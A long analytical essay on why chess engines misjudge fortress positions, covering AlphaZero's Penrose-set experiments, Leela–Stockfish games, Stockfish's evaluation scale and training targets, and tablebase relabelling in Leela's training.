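- 6 are mostly known fortresses, several of them from Guid and Bratko's paper. They include the game between Petrosian and Hazai, both before and after White takes the queen.

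In the second Penrose position, Black has a king, a knight and two bishops crowded into the corner around a8, behind locked pawns. A third bishop is free, but it moves on light squares and White's pawns all stand on dark ones. White can draw by moving the king back and forth between a1 and b2. A person who understood the first position would probably see this quickly, because the idea is the same with the colours exchanged.

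Of the 53 positions, 46 are draws. The other seven are wins or losses, and several look very much like the draws. For example, if Black's bishop on c8 is missing from the second Penrose position, the black king can get out through that square and Black wins.

Nearly all of the answers rest on argument, since the positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. The public tablebases cover only one of them, a seven-piece fortress in which two knights and a pawn defend against a queen and a pawn.

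AlphaZero had to evaluate each position, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. A position counted as solved if the value after a search was within 0.25 of the correct one. On the scale from -1 to +1, anything between -0.5 and +0.5 therefore counted as a draw. The test was lenient enough that AlphaZero could score 100% without evaluating every position accurately.

Because so many of the positions are draws, an engine that valued every position at 0.5 would solve 46 of the 53, or 86.8%. The paper doesn't mention this baseline, but it changes how some of the results look.

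### Training with and without the positions

The researchers trained AlphaZero again for the study, using 400 simulations per move in the training games. They also randomly hid earlier positions from the network some of the time, because a puzzle comes without the moves that led to it.

For these experiments they used their "fast" configuration, which trains in less than a day instead of a week. The resulting engine was significantly weaker, both in matches and on puzzles. In the test it ran one million simulations per position, which would take about 17 seconds at the speed the original AlphaZero ran in its match against Stockfish.

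After normal training, AlphaZero solved only 3.64% of the Penrose set. The researchers then repeated the training but let AlphaZero start self-play games from the positions in the set. They gave it no solutions, so it learned only from the results of its own games. It then solved 96.23%, or 51 of the 53 positions.

This result is better than AlphaZero could have achieved by calling every position a draw. Even if it got all 46 draws right, it must also have solved at least five of the seven wins and losses. The network can therefore learn to tell many of these positions apart, including some that differ by a single piece, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why it failed to do so after normal training.

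Varying the half-move counter in the starting positions raised the score to 100%. The counter started anywhere from 0 to 80, and Zahavy and colleagues describe the change as a way of helping AlphaZero explore. They don't explain in detail why it works, but simple arithmetic suggests a reason. From a counter of 0, White has to survive 50 moves before the fifty-move rule ends the game. From 80, White has to survive only 10. Suppose White picks a losing move 2% of the time. The chance of holding the draw is then

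0.98^50 ≈ 36% from a counter of 0

0.98^10 ≈ 82% from a counter of 80

Games that start with a high counter therefore end in the correct result more often, and the value network trains on those results. A search is also more likely to reach the end of the game when only 20 single moves remain. But the improvement involved only two positions, so it is weak evidence about how much the counter matters in general.

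Practice also helped AlphaZero on a second collection, the Challenge set, where it had to find the right moves instead of evaluating a position. In one puzzle, the solution is for White to give up a bishop on a4 and then lock the board with a series of pawn checks. Friedel considered a position with the same solution a better test than Penrose's. AlphaZero's score on the Challenge set rose from 11.76% to 76.47% with practice. It reached 88.23% when some games started partway through the solutions, and 94.11% when AlphaZero also chose its moves more randomly in training.

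### Percentages that don't fit the set

A score of 3.64% isn't possible on a set of 53 positions, since one position is 1.89% and two are 3.77%. Two out of 55 would be 3.64%, so the researchers may have used a slightly larger version of the set for that run. Similarly, the percentages for the Challenge set fit 17 puzzles, although the paper lists 15. The appendix doesn't explain either mismatch.

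The appendix also gives AlphaZero without practice a score of 40.88% on the Penrose set, apparently with the same configuration and number of simulations. The paper doesn't explain why this is so much higher than 3.64%, though 40.88% would fit an average over three runs (65 correct answers out of 159). A stricter threshold for a correct answer could lower a score, and the researchers tried a threshold of 0.1, but they state that the main results use 0.25.

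If the higher figure is right, practice still raised the score substantially, from about 41% to 96%, but it would be wrong to claim that AlphaZero failed on nearly the whole set. Both figures from before practice are far below the 86.8% that calling every position a draw would score, so in either case AlphaZero wrongly evaluated many drawn positions as wins for one side.

### Value estimates before search

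For two of the positions, Zahavy and colleagues also show the network's output before any search. One is the 2017 position and the other is of the second Penrose type, with the white king on a1 and only two legal moves.

| | 2017 position | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without practice | Roughly equal for all moves | Roughly equal for both moves |
| Value estimate without practice | A win | A win for White |
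| Value after search without practice | A loss | A draw |
| Value estimate with practice | A draw after correct moves, a loss after others | A draw |
| Value after search with practice | The same | A draw |

The row for value estimates without practice is puzzling. In the second position, White has only pawns, while Black has the same number of pawns plus three bishops and a knight, which puts White 12 points behind. If the network really rated White as winning, its error would be in the opposite direction from the one the material proxy predicts.

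A less interesting explanation is that the value estimates may be from Black's point of view. AlphaZero's network normally evaluates a position for the player whose turn it is, and the researchers show an estimate for each of White's moves, after which it is Black's turn. If they didn't flip the sign, "a win" would mean a win for Black. This would also explain why search seemed to turn a win into a loss in the 2017 position, since both values could mean that Black was winning. The paper states that White was winning in the second position, but it doesn't say whose win it means in the first. Until someone checks the sign, these estimates are poor evidence for or against the material proxy.

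Search corrected the error in the second position but not in the 2017 one, possibly because the second position has fewer legal moves. In its basic version, White has two legal moves and Black has eight replies to each. In the 2017 position, White has seven legal moves, and Black has 19 replies, all bishop moves, to each of the four king moves. With fewer branches, a million simulations can go deeper and are more likely to reach repetitions. This fits the earlier finding that Fritz, Komodo and Stockfish could identify the draw with only one bishop on the board.

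After practice, the network's value estimates were right even before search. In the 2017 position, it rated White's king moves as draws and the other moves as losses. Two of the losing moves capture a rook, which reduces Black's material lead by five points. The network therefore rated White's position lower after these captures than after the king moves, while a piece count would rate it higher. It had learned this from the results of its own games.

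The experiment doesn't settle whether the original estimates were poor forecasts of AlphaZero's own games. Before practice, its policy gave about the same probability to all seven of White's moves in the 2017 position, three of which lose. An engine that picked moves that way would soon take a rook or push the wrong pawn, so a value estimate that favoured Black could be a fair prediction of the self-play result, even though the position is a draw with perfect play. But with search, AlphaZero might have held the draw as easily as the engines of 2017 did. The researchers could have checked by letting the original AlphaZero play both sides from the position, but they don't report any such games.

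Practice gave the network many examples of the position, and it probably also taught AlphaZero to defend it better, which would bring the self-play result closer to a draw. The improvement therefore fits both explanations for the earlier evaluation, that the network lacked experience and that self-play differs from perfect play. It is harder to reconcile with a preference for material that training can't remove, but few people would claim that the material proxy is that rigid.

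### A team of different players

The researchers mainly wanted to see whether a varied group of players could solve more puzzles than a single player. They trained a team of ten, all sharing one network that received the player's number as an extra input. Nine were rewarded both for winning and for playing differently, which was measured by where their pieces stood on average. The tenth was rewarded only for winning. Together, the ten played as many training games as AlphaZero did alone.

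The team used the stronger, full configuration and searched each position with 100 million simulations, the most that fitted in memory. None of the players practised on the puzzles. Together they solved 30 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set (56.6%), including both of the original Penrose positions. Some of the players solved those two, but others, and AlphaZero itself, did not.

This suggests that AlphaZero doesn't need to practise on a position to evaluate it correctly, and that more varied games can help. Zahavy and colleagues argue that a position unlike any in one player's games may be more familiar to another.

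The team's score may make its players look better than they were. Under one of the paper's scoring methods, a position counts as solved if any of the ten players solves it, even if nobody could have told beforehand which player to trust. Choosing from ten opinions is a big help when the only possible answers are a win, a draw and a loss. If each player solved just 8% of the positions, independently of the others, the team would solve

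1 - 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

which is almost exactly the reported score. The players' answers were surely not independent, so this isn't an estimate of how good they were. But it shows that a team score of 56.6% doesn't require any player to understand fortresses well.

A fair comparison would give AlphaZero ten attempts too. The researchers did something similar on ordinary Lichess puzzles, giving the team's best player several searches with different random seeds, and the varied team still solved more. This supports the idea that variety helps, but those puzzles come from human games and are solved by finding moves, so the result may not carry over to locked positions.

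### Does practice carry over to other fortresses?

AlphaZero earned its near-perfect score on the same positions it had practised on. It could have learned a general idea, such as that bishops are useless against pawns on the other colour, or only the answers to those 53 positions. To find out which, the researchers ran two more experiments in which AlphaZero practised on 36 of the positions and then evaluated the other 17.

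| Practice positions | Test positions | Solved | Calling everything a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 chosen at random | The remaining 17 | 88.24% | About 87% |
| 12 of the second Penrose type, 18 blocked positions and 6 others, mostly fortresses | The 2017 position and its 16 variations | 11.76% | 88.24% |

In the first experiment AlphaZero solved 15 of the 17 test positions, but this is weaker evidence than the score suggests for Zahavy and colleagues' conclusion that it generalizes well to similar positions. Because the split was random, nearly every test position has close relatives among the practice positions, sometimes differing only by an extra bishop. An engine that called every position a draw would also be expected to score about 15, since about 15 of 17 positions chosen at random from the set would be draws. To show that AlphaZero could recognise which new positions were draws,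 the researchers would have to report its results for the wins and losses separately.

The second experiment was much harder, and AlphaZero solved only 2 of the 17 positions. The paper describes this as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but the 36 practice positions also included all the blocked positions and fortresses. The failure is more striking because AlphaZero had practised on 31 draws, many of them with one side far ahead in material, and still got at least 13 of the 15 draws in the 2017 family wrong. It evidently hadn't learned to call every strange position a draw, so that explanation of the first experiment is less likely, though still possible.

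The failure also suggests that AlphaZero hadn't learned the idea a person would use. In both Penrose positions, the free bishops can't attack any of White's pawns because the pawns stand on squares of the other colour. A player who had grasped this in the second position could apply it to the first straight away. AlphaZero couldn't, even after practising on 12 versions of the second position and on blocked positions that use the same idea.

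Such a network might still be able to learn a general idea of a fortress. The experiment used only thirty-six starting positions, many of them variations on the same theme, and practice on thousands of different fortresses might have a different effect. The experiment also used the weaker configuration of AlphaZero, and the paper reports only one way of dividing the set by type.

A 2021 study of Leela by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson supports the same conclusion. As Zahavy and colleagues describe it, he collected fortresses, made variations by adding or removing pieces, and tested several of Leela's networks on them. After a million simulations, even the best network hadn't solved them all. The search often hadn't explored the right move enough. In other cases, Leela found the right move but still misevaluated the position, much as the engines of 2017 did with Penrose's position. Steingrimsson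 concluded that Leela generalized poorly to such positions and that more exploration helped.

The Penrose set would allow a better test than either split. It has eight families: the two Penrose positions and the six groups of blocked positions. Researchers could leave out one family at a time, have AlphaZero practise on the others, and compare its scores on the missing family before and after practice. Adding more wins and losses that look like fortresses would also prevent AlphaZero from scoring well just by answering "draw". If the scores rose on most of the missing families, AlphaZero would probably have learned something general about fortresses.

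## Fortresses in games between Leela and Stockfish

Penrose designed his positions to defeat computers, and no normal game would lead to them, but engines also reach fortresses when they play each other. In each of two games, Leela held a fortress against Stockfish while Stockfish's evaluation showed a winning advantage. Stockfish's network scored the positions like ordinary wins, and its search couldn't look far enough ahead to correct the score. A network of Leela's newer type evaluated one of the two positions fairly well without any search. People picked these games because they were striking, so they can't show how often either engine evaluates a fortress correctly.

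### One move to save the game

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) describes game 189 of the rapid event in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, a series of online engine tournaments. Leela was close to losing, and only one move, Kg7, still drew. Leela played it and built a fortress. Stockfish evaluated the position as seven points in its own favor even after searching 11 billion nodes, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves.

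Monroe also gives the output for this position from CF-240M, a network of a newer design called the Chessformer. Its policy gave Kg7 a probability of 92.8%. Its value estimate for Leela's side was a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss. These figures come from a single evaluation without search, so the network needed one look at a position that Stockfish misjudged after 11 billion. (A different Leela network, with about 190 million parameters, had played the game.)

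On the scale from -1 to +1, the estimate is 0.022 - 0.215, or about -0.19, when the correct value is 0. It could still be a reasonable forecast of the result when the defender sometimes makes mistakes. If the defender has to find three moves like Kg7 and plays each with a probability of 0.928, it finds all three about 80% of the time and loses the other 20%, which is close to the network's 21.5% probability of a loss.

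### A queen for a closed board

The second game is from April 2025, in an event called Classical Cup 4. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Stockfish, playing White, considered its position essentially a certain win. It had an attack on Black's king and a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and it was about to win another pawn on h6. The rest of the game went as follows:

1. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen with Qxf5, and White recaptured with the pawn from e4.
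2. Leela put its bishop on f6, a rook on e7, its king on d8 and its knight on f8. Stockfish brought its rooks to e1 and e4 and its queen to f3, but none of them could get into Black's position.
3. On move 83 Stockfish tried to break through by sacrificing on e5. Both of its rooks captured there, and Black recaptured both times.
4. White's pawn got as far as f7, but Black's pieces covered every square where the queen could enter. The players drew after 132 moves.

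Stockfish's high evaluation before the sacrifice and its wrong evaluation of the fortress probably have the same cause. A search rejects a defence if it evaluates the resulting position as bad for the defender. If Stockfish rated the position after Qxf5 as even better for White, nothing in its search would have led it to avoid the sacrifice a few moves earlier.

Chess players knew fortresses well. Hazai had saved his 1970 game against Petrosian by giving up his queen for a knight. In 2018, Leela Chess Zero's *Achilles heel of Chess engines* listed more than 20 blocked positions that engines couldn't yet handle. In one, Black gives up the queen for a knight on f5, and White is five points ahead but can't break through. The article said Leela was as bad at fortresses as older engines, but predicted that neural networks would learn them from more training games.

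Leela's better judgment in this game didn't decide the match, which Stockfish won.

### What a score of +7 means

Engine scores used to be close to a count of pawns, so a score of +7 in a fortress could mean only that one side was seven pawns ahead. A pawn count no longer explains such a score from Stockfish, because version 15.1 tied the scale to the chance of winning. According to Stockfish's documentation, a score of +1 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and a score of 0 means that a draw is almost certain. The developers set the scale using games that Stockfish plays against itself. In Stockfish's *WDL model*, a score of +1 at move 32 corresponds to winning half of these games at the longer of the project's usual time limits.

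Two S-shaped curves convert a score x into chances of winning and losing:

win = 1 / (1 + e^((1 - x)/b))

loss = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + x)/b))

The number b sets how quickly the chances change with the score, and it varies with the stage of the game. The table uses b = 0.25 for illustration because it makes a draw about 96% likely at a score of 0.

| Score | Win | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 96% |
| +0.5 | 12% | 88% |
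| +1 | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 98% | 2% |
| +3 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| +7 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

For more than 100 moves in game 189, Stockfish's score amounted to a near-certain win. The Chessformer's estimate for the same position would convert to a score of only about +0.6 or +0.7 from Stockfish's side.

The scale can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about a fortress. If Stockfish wins 9,999 out of 10,000 positions that it scores at +7, the scale is accurate for those positions as a group, even if the remaining one is a dead draw.

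Before Kg7, Stockfish's score may have been a fair prediction of the results of its own games. If Stockfish had been playing Black, it might well have missed Kg7, because an engine that scores every Black move as losing has little basis for choosing the one that draws. But this can't explain the high scores later in the game, when the fortress was in place and Stockfish repeatedly failed to make progress against it.

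### What Stockfish's network learns

Nobody trains Stockfish's network to count material. *lightning module*, a file from its training program, shows how the program computes the target for each position. It takes a score that an engine has already given the position and uses curves like those above to convert it into an expected result E between 0 and 1. It then mixes E with the actual result of the game, scored 1, ½ or 0:

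target = λ × E + (1 - λ) × result

The network learns only from the engine's scores when λ is 1 and only from game results when λ is 0. The value can also change gradually during training. The developer of the engine Arasan wrote in *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (jdart, 2022) that he used 0.75 for his own program and believed Stockfish used 1.

The choice of λ matters a great deal for fortresses. Suppose a training game ends in a draw after a long fortress, but the engine scored the fortress positions as certain wins. With λ at 1, the target is a certain win, and the draw has no effect on it. With λ at 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88, which is a score of about +1.3 on the scale in the table. That is still too high for a drawn position, but much closer to correct than +7.

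The engine that supplies the scores matters even more, and Stockfish now uses Leela. Version 14's training data combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish itself. According to Stockfish's release notes, the developers trained version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The notes don't give the value of λ. If the Leela network recognizes a fortress, the target is roughly right, and Stockfish's network learns from a more accurate score than its own.

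Stockfish's network may still fail to reproduce that judgment, because it has to be fast. Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful computers, while Leela managed about 20,000 a second on the graphics cards used for the matches in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). The hardware isn't comparable, but a network that runs at Stockfish's speed has to be far smaller than Leela's, and it may be too small to capture rare exceptions. Limited capacity didn't explain AlphaZero's failures on the Penrose set, but it could partly explain Stockfish's.

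The design of the network may also favour material. In versions from around the time of these games, the evaluation added a sum of learned values for each piece on its square, which is close to a piece count, to a score for how the pieces worked together. In a fortress, the second part has to cancel most of the first. A network trained on too few fortresses to learn this would give a score that follows material, even though its training target doesn't.

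Stockfish dropped the handwritten piece values of its older versions before the 2025 game, so they did not affect it. Its release notes date the removal to version 16.1, and the Chessprogramming wiki dates it one release earlier. Version 17 was out by September 2024.

### Why searching longer doesn't help

Stockfish's alpha-beta search returns the evaluation of a single position at the end of one line. If every position it evaluates in a fortress scores between +6.8 and +7.2, the final score must also fall in that range, whether the search looks 10 moves ahead or 40.

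A person would notice that nothing had changed and suspect a draw. Guid and Bratko used this clue when they looked for evaluations that stopped rising with depth. But an ordinary alpha-beta search has no step that compares scores at different depths to check whether White is stuck, so it doesn't distinguish making progress from merely keeping an advantage.

As in Leela's search, only reaching an actual draw would correct the score, and the end of the fifty-move count may be 100 single moves away. If each side had two sensible moves at every turn, there would be 2^100 lines, or about 10^30. Many of these lines lead to the same positions, and Stockfish saves work by storing its results, but White can restart the count with a spare pawn move or a sacrifice. In game 189, a capture or pawn move must have restarted the count at least once, because Stockfish played on for more than 100 moves.

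### How the half-move counter lowers the score

Stockfish does have a rule that reduces its evaluation when nothing is happening. Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, introduced an early form of it for endgames and mentioned fortresses as one place where it would bring the evaluation closer to a draw. De Man, again posting as syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes a more recent version. If c is the half-move counter and v the evaluation, Stockfish replaces v with

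v × (1 - c/212)

The rule removes only 47% of the evaluation by a count of 100. In the same discussion, Ras (2025) describes a stronger rule in his own engine. It leaves the evaluation unchanged for the first 40 single moves, then reduces it steadily to 10% of its original value at a count of 100. The table shows what each rule does to an evaluation of +7.

| Half-move counter | Stockfish's rule | Ras's rule |
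|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7.0 | +7.0 |
| 40 | +5.7 | +7.0 |
| 60 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| 80 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| 99 | +3.7 | +0.8 |

With the counter at 99, one move before the draw, Stockfish's rule alone would still leave a score that means a near-certain win. In practice the score falls to 0 earlier, once the search reaches the end of the count and finds no good way to restart it. In a fortress, the score therefore typically declines slowly for dozens of moves and then suddenly drops to 0.

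The rule can also make Stockfish prefer a drastic move to waiting. Suppose the counter is at 80, which reduces an evaluation of +7 to +4.4. A sacrifice that lowers the undamped evaluation to +5 but resets the counter to 0 scores +5.0, so Stockfish ranks it above waiting. This may have contributed to the rook sacrifice on move 83 of the 2025 game. The counter was at most 69, so the rule would have reduced the evaluation by at most about a third. The sacrifice did no harm there, and The Spectator Australia calls it White's only try. In a less secure position, a move made to avoid the draw could lose the game, as Rybka's did against Nakamura.

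A stronger rule would make Stockfish's scores more accurate in fortresses, but its developers accept changes mainly on the results of test games. They try more than 10,000 ideas a year this way, as Monroe and colleagues note. Fortresses decide few games, so a change that handles them correctly adds very little strength, and it fails the test if it weakens play even slightly elsewhere. Ras similarly regards his rule as more a matter of style than of playing strength.

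Stockfish's developers say it has nevertheless improved. Version 18, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146* (2026) dates to 31 January 2026, makes heavier use of correction history. When a deeper search gives a different result from the network's first evaluation, the program stores the difference and applies it to later positions that share some feature, such as the same arrangement of pawns. This suits fortresses because the pawns hardly move, so a correction found in one position can apply to the others.

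Stockfish's release notes state that this and other changes let version 18 evaluate fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figures. The correction depends on a difference between the initial evaluation and the result of a deeper search, so it can't help if both are +7. Earlier versions played both games, so the scores from those games may overstate how badly version 18 would do.

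### The Chessformer

Leela's newer networks differ from AlphaZero's in both design and training data. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring squares. The Chessformer is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. Leela's versions receive much the same information as AlphaZero's network did, including the half-move counter. They can therefore learn from games how a rising counter affects the result, and don't need a formula like Stockfish's.

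In every layer, each square receives information from all the others, and the network calculates how much weight to give each one. Information about a pawn at the far end of a file can therefore reach a rook's square in a single step. The 2026 version also adjusts these weights according to the whole position. Monroe and colleagues argue that this helps because distant squares affect each other less when fixed pawns close the board. CF-240M, from 2024, was simpler. It learned adjustments for each pair of squares in training and applied the same ones in every position.

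CF-240M has 243 million parameters and was trained on 500 million games that an earlier Leela transformer played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. At about 200 positions per game, those games contain some 100 billion positions, and training sampled about 15 billion of them. One of the network's outputs learned to predict whether the game ended in a win, a draw or a loss. Other outputs learned to predict the search's estimate of the position, which speeds up training. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that Leela's released Chessformer learned from the same two targets as AlphaZero. Neither network was trained to predict material.

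The amount of training data matters for the missing-experience explanation. If one self-play game in 10,000 contained a long fortress, AlphaZero's 44 million games would include about 4,400, and CF-240M's 500 million would include 50,000. If the Chessformer is better at fortresses, the additional examples may be the reason. But the design changed at the same time, and nobody has trained the old design on the new data and compared the two on fortresses.

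The newer design, Chessformer, is stronger overall. In matches of 2,000 games at three time limits, Leela was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger with a 191-million-parameter Chessformer than with a convolutional network of about the same size. Leela also finished ahead of Stockfish in three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating it in the final of one of them.

Leela's value estimates have improved too. When CF-240M chose the move with the best resulting value estimate, it solved 97.6% of a set of puzzles, compared with 82.1% for AlphaZero's network used in the same way. But puzzles, like the tablebase tests, measure whether a network chooses the right move, not how accurate its value estimates are.

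### Removing a pawn that traps a rook

Monroe's 2024 preprint also directly tests whether the value estimate follows material, by comparing two positions that differ by one pawn. In the first, White has a trapped rook and a pawn on b2, and CF-240M gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning. Removing the pawn improves Black's material balance by one point but lowers the estimate to 17.1%. The 2026 paper omits both this test and game 189.

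The pawn on b2 evidently helps shut in White's own rook, so removing it gives the rook a way out. Removing it also lowers the policy's probability for Black's pawn move b4 from 37% to 4.76%, presumably because b4 no longer keeps the rook trapped.

Removing a white pawn cut the estimate of Black's chances by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with a plain material proxy. If the estimate depended only on Black's material minus White's, and never fell as that difference rose, removing a white pawn could not lower it. This holds whatever values the pieces have, as long as a pawn is worth something, so one such pair of positions is enough to refute the claim that the estimate depends only on material in this way.

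The network could still be tracking a less crude proxy, such as how much material each side will have ten moves later. A trapped rook does little and may eventually be lost, so a network that predicted future material might also rate Black lower once the rook could escape, since White would have given up a pawn to save a rook. The same proxy could explain the error with the pawn on c7 in the king-and-rook ending.

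Game 189 is better evidence against the idea that the value estimate is a forecast of future material. Stockfish was not about to lose its extra material, so such a forecast would still have favoured Stockfish, but CF-240M gave a draw by far the highest probability. Together, the two examples suggest that the Chessformer's value estimate can differ from both the current and the expected piece count when they don't match the result. They don't show that it always does, or that material has little influence on it in ordinary positions.

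### Does Leela really do better?

Some people deny that Leela has any advantage over Stockfish in fortresses. An online essay, which argues that an AI could defeat humanity without surpassing people at everything, uses a blocked position to show the limits of Stockfish. White's extra pieces can't get through, so Black can draw by moving the king back and forth, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. The author adds in passing that Leela does no better on such positions.

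The claim has some support, since Leela's developers agreed with it in 2018 and AlphaZero misjudged most of the Penrose positions before practising on them. A composed position may also look very different from Leela's training games, so a network could recognize fortresses that arise in play and still fail on a simple composed one. The two games can't rule this out, because both fortresses came from normal play.

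But the claim is too broad to cover every version of Leela. The author doesn't say which network he tried, how long it searched or what evaluation it gave, and in game 189 a newer network clearly did much better than Stockfish. Most plausibly, the claim was true of older networks and may still be true of many composed positions, but newer networks recognize at least some fortresses from real games.

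It is unknown how many fortresses the engines recognize. Monroe works with the Leela team and chose examples to show what the new design can do, and The Spectator Australia's columnist chose a beautiful game. Even if Leela misjudged nine fortresses out of ten, engine games would still supply examples like these. Leela was defending both times, so the games show that it could reach a fortress, but not whether it would evaluate one as a draw if it had the extra material. The tablebase tests do give error rates, and in lopsided endings both engines erred more often in draws than in wins, but those tests scored moves rather than evaluations and used older versions of the engines.

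Engine tournaments could supply a fairer sample, because they usually publish each engine's evaluation along with its moves. A researcher could collect every drawn game in which either engine's score stayed above +3 for at least 50 moves, and count how often Leela was wrong. Adding won games with equally high and static scores would show whether an engine that gives a low score recognizes fortresses or just gives low scores in closed positions. The researcher could then run the current versions of both engines on all the positions, giving them equal time and having each evaluate both sides.

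## Changing how drawn endings appear in training

Dietrich Kappe, a programmer who trains his own networks for Leela, built a network called Ender that plays only endgames. He explained in a 2018 reply in *Train for endgames separately* (Oreopoulos, 2018) that he had first tried to teach a network directly from tablebases, but perfect play gave too little variety in positions and moves. He instead trained Ender on games that began in endgame positions. It first played against Stockfish 9 with tablebases, and later against itself with six-piece tablebases.

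Replying to carldaman, in *Leela endgame training?*, Kappe reports that one change did more for Ender's evaluations than any other. He gave 10% of the starting positions a random half-move counter between 0 and 99. Evaluations of drawn endings then moved towards zero, and as an example he gives 0.2 instead of 2.5. (The unit is presumably pawns, since a value estimate can't exceed 1.)

This is a developer's report and not a controlled comparison. Kappe doesn't give the number of positions or the amount of search. He also doesn't mention won endings, which matter because a network that rated everything closer to a draw would show the same improvement.

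### Why a random counter could help

As with the Penrose positions, a game that starts near the fifty-move limit gives the defender less time to slip. In a fortress that takes a little care to hold, a random counter could improve the estimates as follows:

1. Some games start with the counter at 90 or more. Unless someone captures or moves a pawn, they end within 10 single moves, so the defender nearly always survives.
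2. Training labels the positions from these games with 0, so the network learns that this arrangement with a high counter is a draw.
3. A search from a counter of 84 can now reach such positions after six single moves and find values near 0 there. For the defender, moves that keep the fortress then score better than moves that let the attacker in.
4. The defender therefore holds more often from 84, those games supply more correct labels, and the same thing can happen from 78, 72 and so on.

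The extra draws alone would hardly change the training data. A defender who errs on 2% of turns, as in the Penrose example, holds the draw in about 36% of games that start with the counter at 0 and about 62% of games that start with a random counter. But only a tenth of the games get a random counter, so the overall share rises from 36% to about 39%. If the counter caused a drop from 2.5 to 0.2, most of the effect must have come from the third and fourth steps, or from the network applying what it had learned at high counters to low ones.

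A network could instead learn from these games only that any position with a high counter is probably a draw. Leela seems to have learned that already. Nico van Dijk, who also took part in the discussion Oreopoulos started, noticed that its evaluation slowly fell in tournament games as the fifty-move limit approached. Michael Simkin replied that Leela could still show +3 for 40 moves in a complete draw. Kappe's figure of 0.2 would be most informative if he measured it with the counter at 0, but he doesn't give the counter. Evaluating the same drawn and won endings at counters of 0 and 90 would show whether Ender had learned about the positions or only about the counter. It is also unclear which of the two explains DeepMind's gain from varying the counter on the Penrose positions.

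Ender played endgames well for its size. In a 400-game match from positions with 12 pieces, it won 144 games, lost 94 and drew 162 against an ordinary Leela network with the same number of layers (Kappe, 2018, *Ender 62 Released*). That is a lead of about 44 Elo points, with a margin of error of 26. Another user repeated the match over 100 games and found nearly the same lead. These results can't isolate the effect of the counters, because Ender also trained only on endgames while its opponent had to learn the whole game.

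### Noise in Leela's training games

Kappe changed the starting positions of games. The Leela project had a related problem with the results of its games. In April 2018, Jordache complained in *Leela slowly but surely learning the bishop & knight checkmate* that Leela rated king and two bishops against king at a steady 80%, although it won that ending every time.

The user evalon32 explained that Leela won every time when it played its best moves, but that its training games included deliberately random moves. A lone king can't win, so Leela's expected score of 80% meant 60% wins and 40% draws. He then played 100 games under training conditions, and Leela won 70. On a scale from -1 to +1, the value estimate was +0.6, the self-play result was about +0.7 and the perfect-play result was +1. Few people have measured all three for the same ending. In this one, the estimate was much closer to the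 self-play result than to the perfect-play result.

Simkin thought the same noise explained Leela's high evaluations of drawn endings. He argued that the training games contained so many mistakes that few ended in draws, so Leela learned that one side was nearly always winning. He suggested switching off the random moves from some point in each game. Others worried that Leela would then forget how to answer weak moves.

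Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) describes a trial of this kind. A small network called test53 trained on games with no randomness in the endgame and was "clearly weaker" than its predecessor, test52. The project reports only playing strength, so test53 may still have evaluated drawn endings better than test52 did. But the result is consistent with Kappe's experience that a network needs some imperfect play to train on enough different positions.

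Test52 had tried another remedy that van Dijk had also proposed, mixing the search's evaluation into the training target, much as Stockfish's training program can. Suppose the search gives a drawn position +0.1 and the attacker then wins through a blunder. An equal mix makes the label +0.55 instead of +1. But if the search misjudges a fortress, mixing makes the correct label of a drawn game less accurate, as it does for Stockfish. Simkin similarly objected that a network that doesn't recognise draws won't learn to from its own search values. Test52 was about as strong as the network before it, though it also changed how training handled illegal moves.

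### Replacing results with tablebase results

Tablebases allow the project to keep the random moves and correct the labels afterwards. The project began doing this in a run called test30, which Leela Chess Zero described in September 2018. Volunteers' computers went on playing games without tablebases, and the project's server went through each finished game:

1. It looked for the first position with five or fewer pieces that came directly after a capture or pawn move, with castling no longer possible. At that moment the half-move counter is 0.
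2. It looked up the tablebase result and gave it to that position and every earlier one, in place of the result of the game.
3. It looked for the next such position, gave the new result to all the positions in between, and continued to the end of the game.

A blunder in a five-piece ending therefore no longer changed the labels of the middlegame positions that led to it. The next table shows the effect on 100 invented training games that pass through the same eight-piece position. The position is a draw with perfect play, and the defender wins none of the games.

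| Course of the game | Games | Attacker's wins as played | Attacker's wins after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with more than five pieces left | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaches a won five-piece ending | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Reaches a drawn five-piece ending | 45 | 23 | 0 |
| All games | 100 | 45 | 25 |

The average label, which is the value training pushes the network towards, falls from +0.45 to +0.25. It stays above 0 because the defender made some mistakes before the game came down to five pieces. Larger tablebases would correct more of these labels, since the server could look up the result earlier.

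Some labels inside the tablebase range also stay wrong. In the rook ending from Haque's thesis, White's move Kc3 lets Black draw with Rb6. If Black misses Rb6 and White promotes safely, the server's next look-up comes after the mistake and finds a win, so the server also labels the drawn position after Kc3 as a win. Positions after the last look-up keep the result of the game, at least under the 2018 procedure.

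Before the trial, some users feared that tablebases would do harm. In the discussion Jordache started, one of them, Trevor G, argued that Leela might get very different evaluations for six-piece and five-piece positions, and learn to give up valuable pieces just to reach five. He also thought it would train on fewer late endgames. Those objections apply mainly to stopping games once they reach the tablebase. Under relabelling, games continue to the end, and the six-piece positions before the look-up also get the corrected result, which should make any jump in evaluation smaller.

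### What relabelling did to Leela

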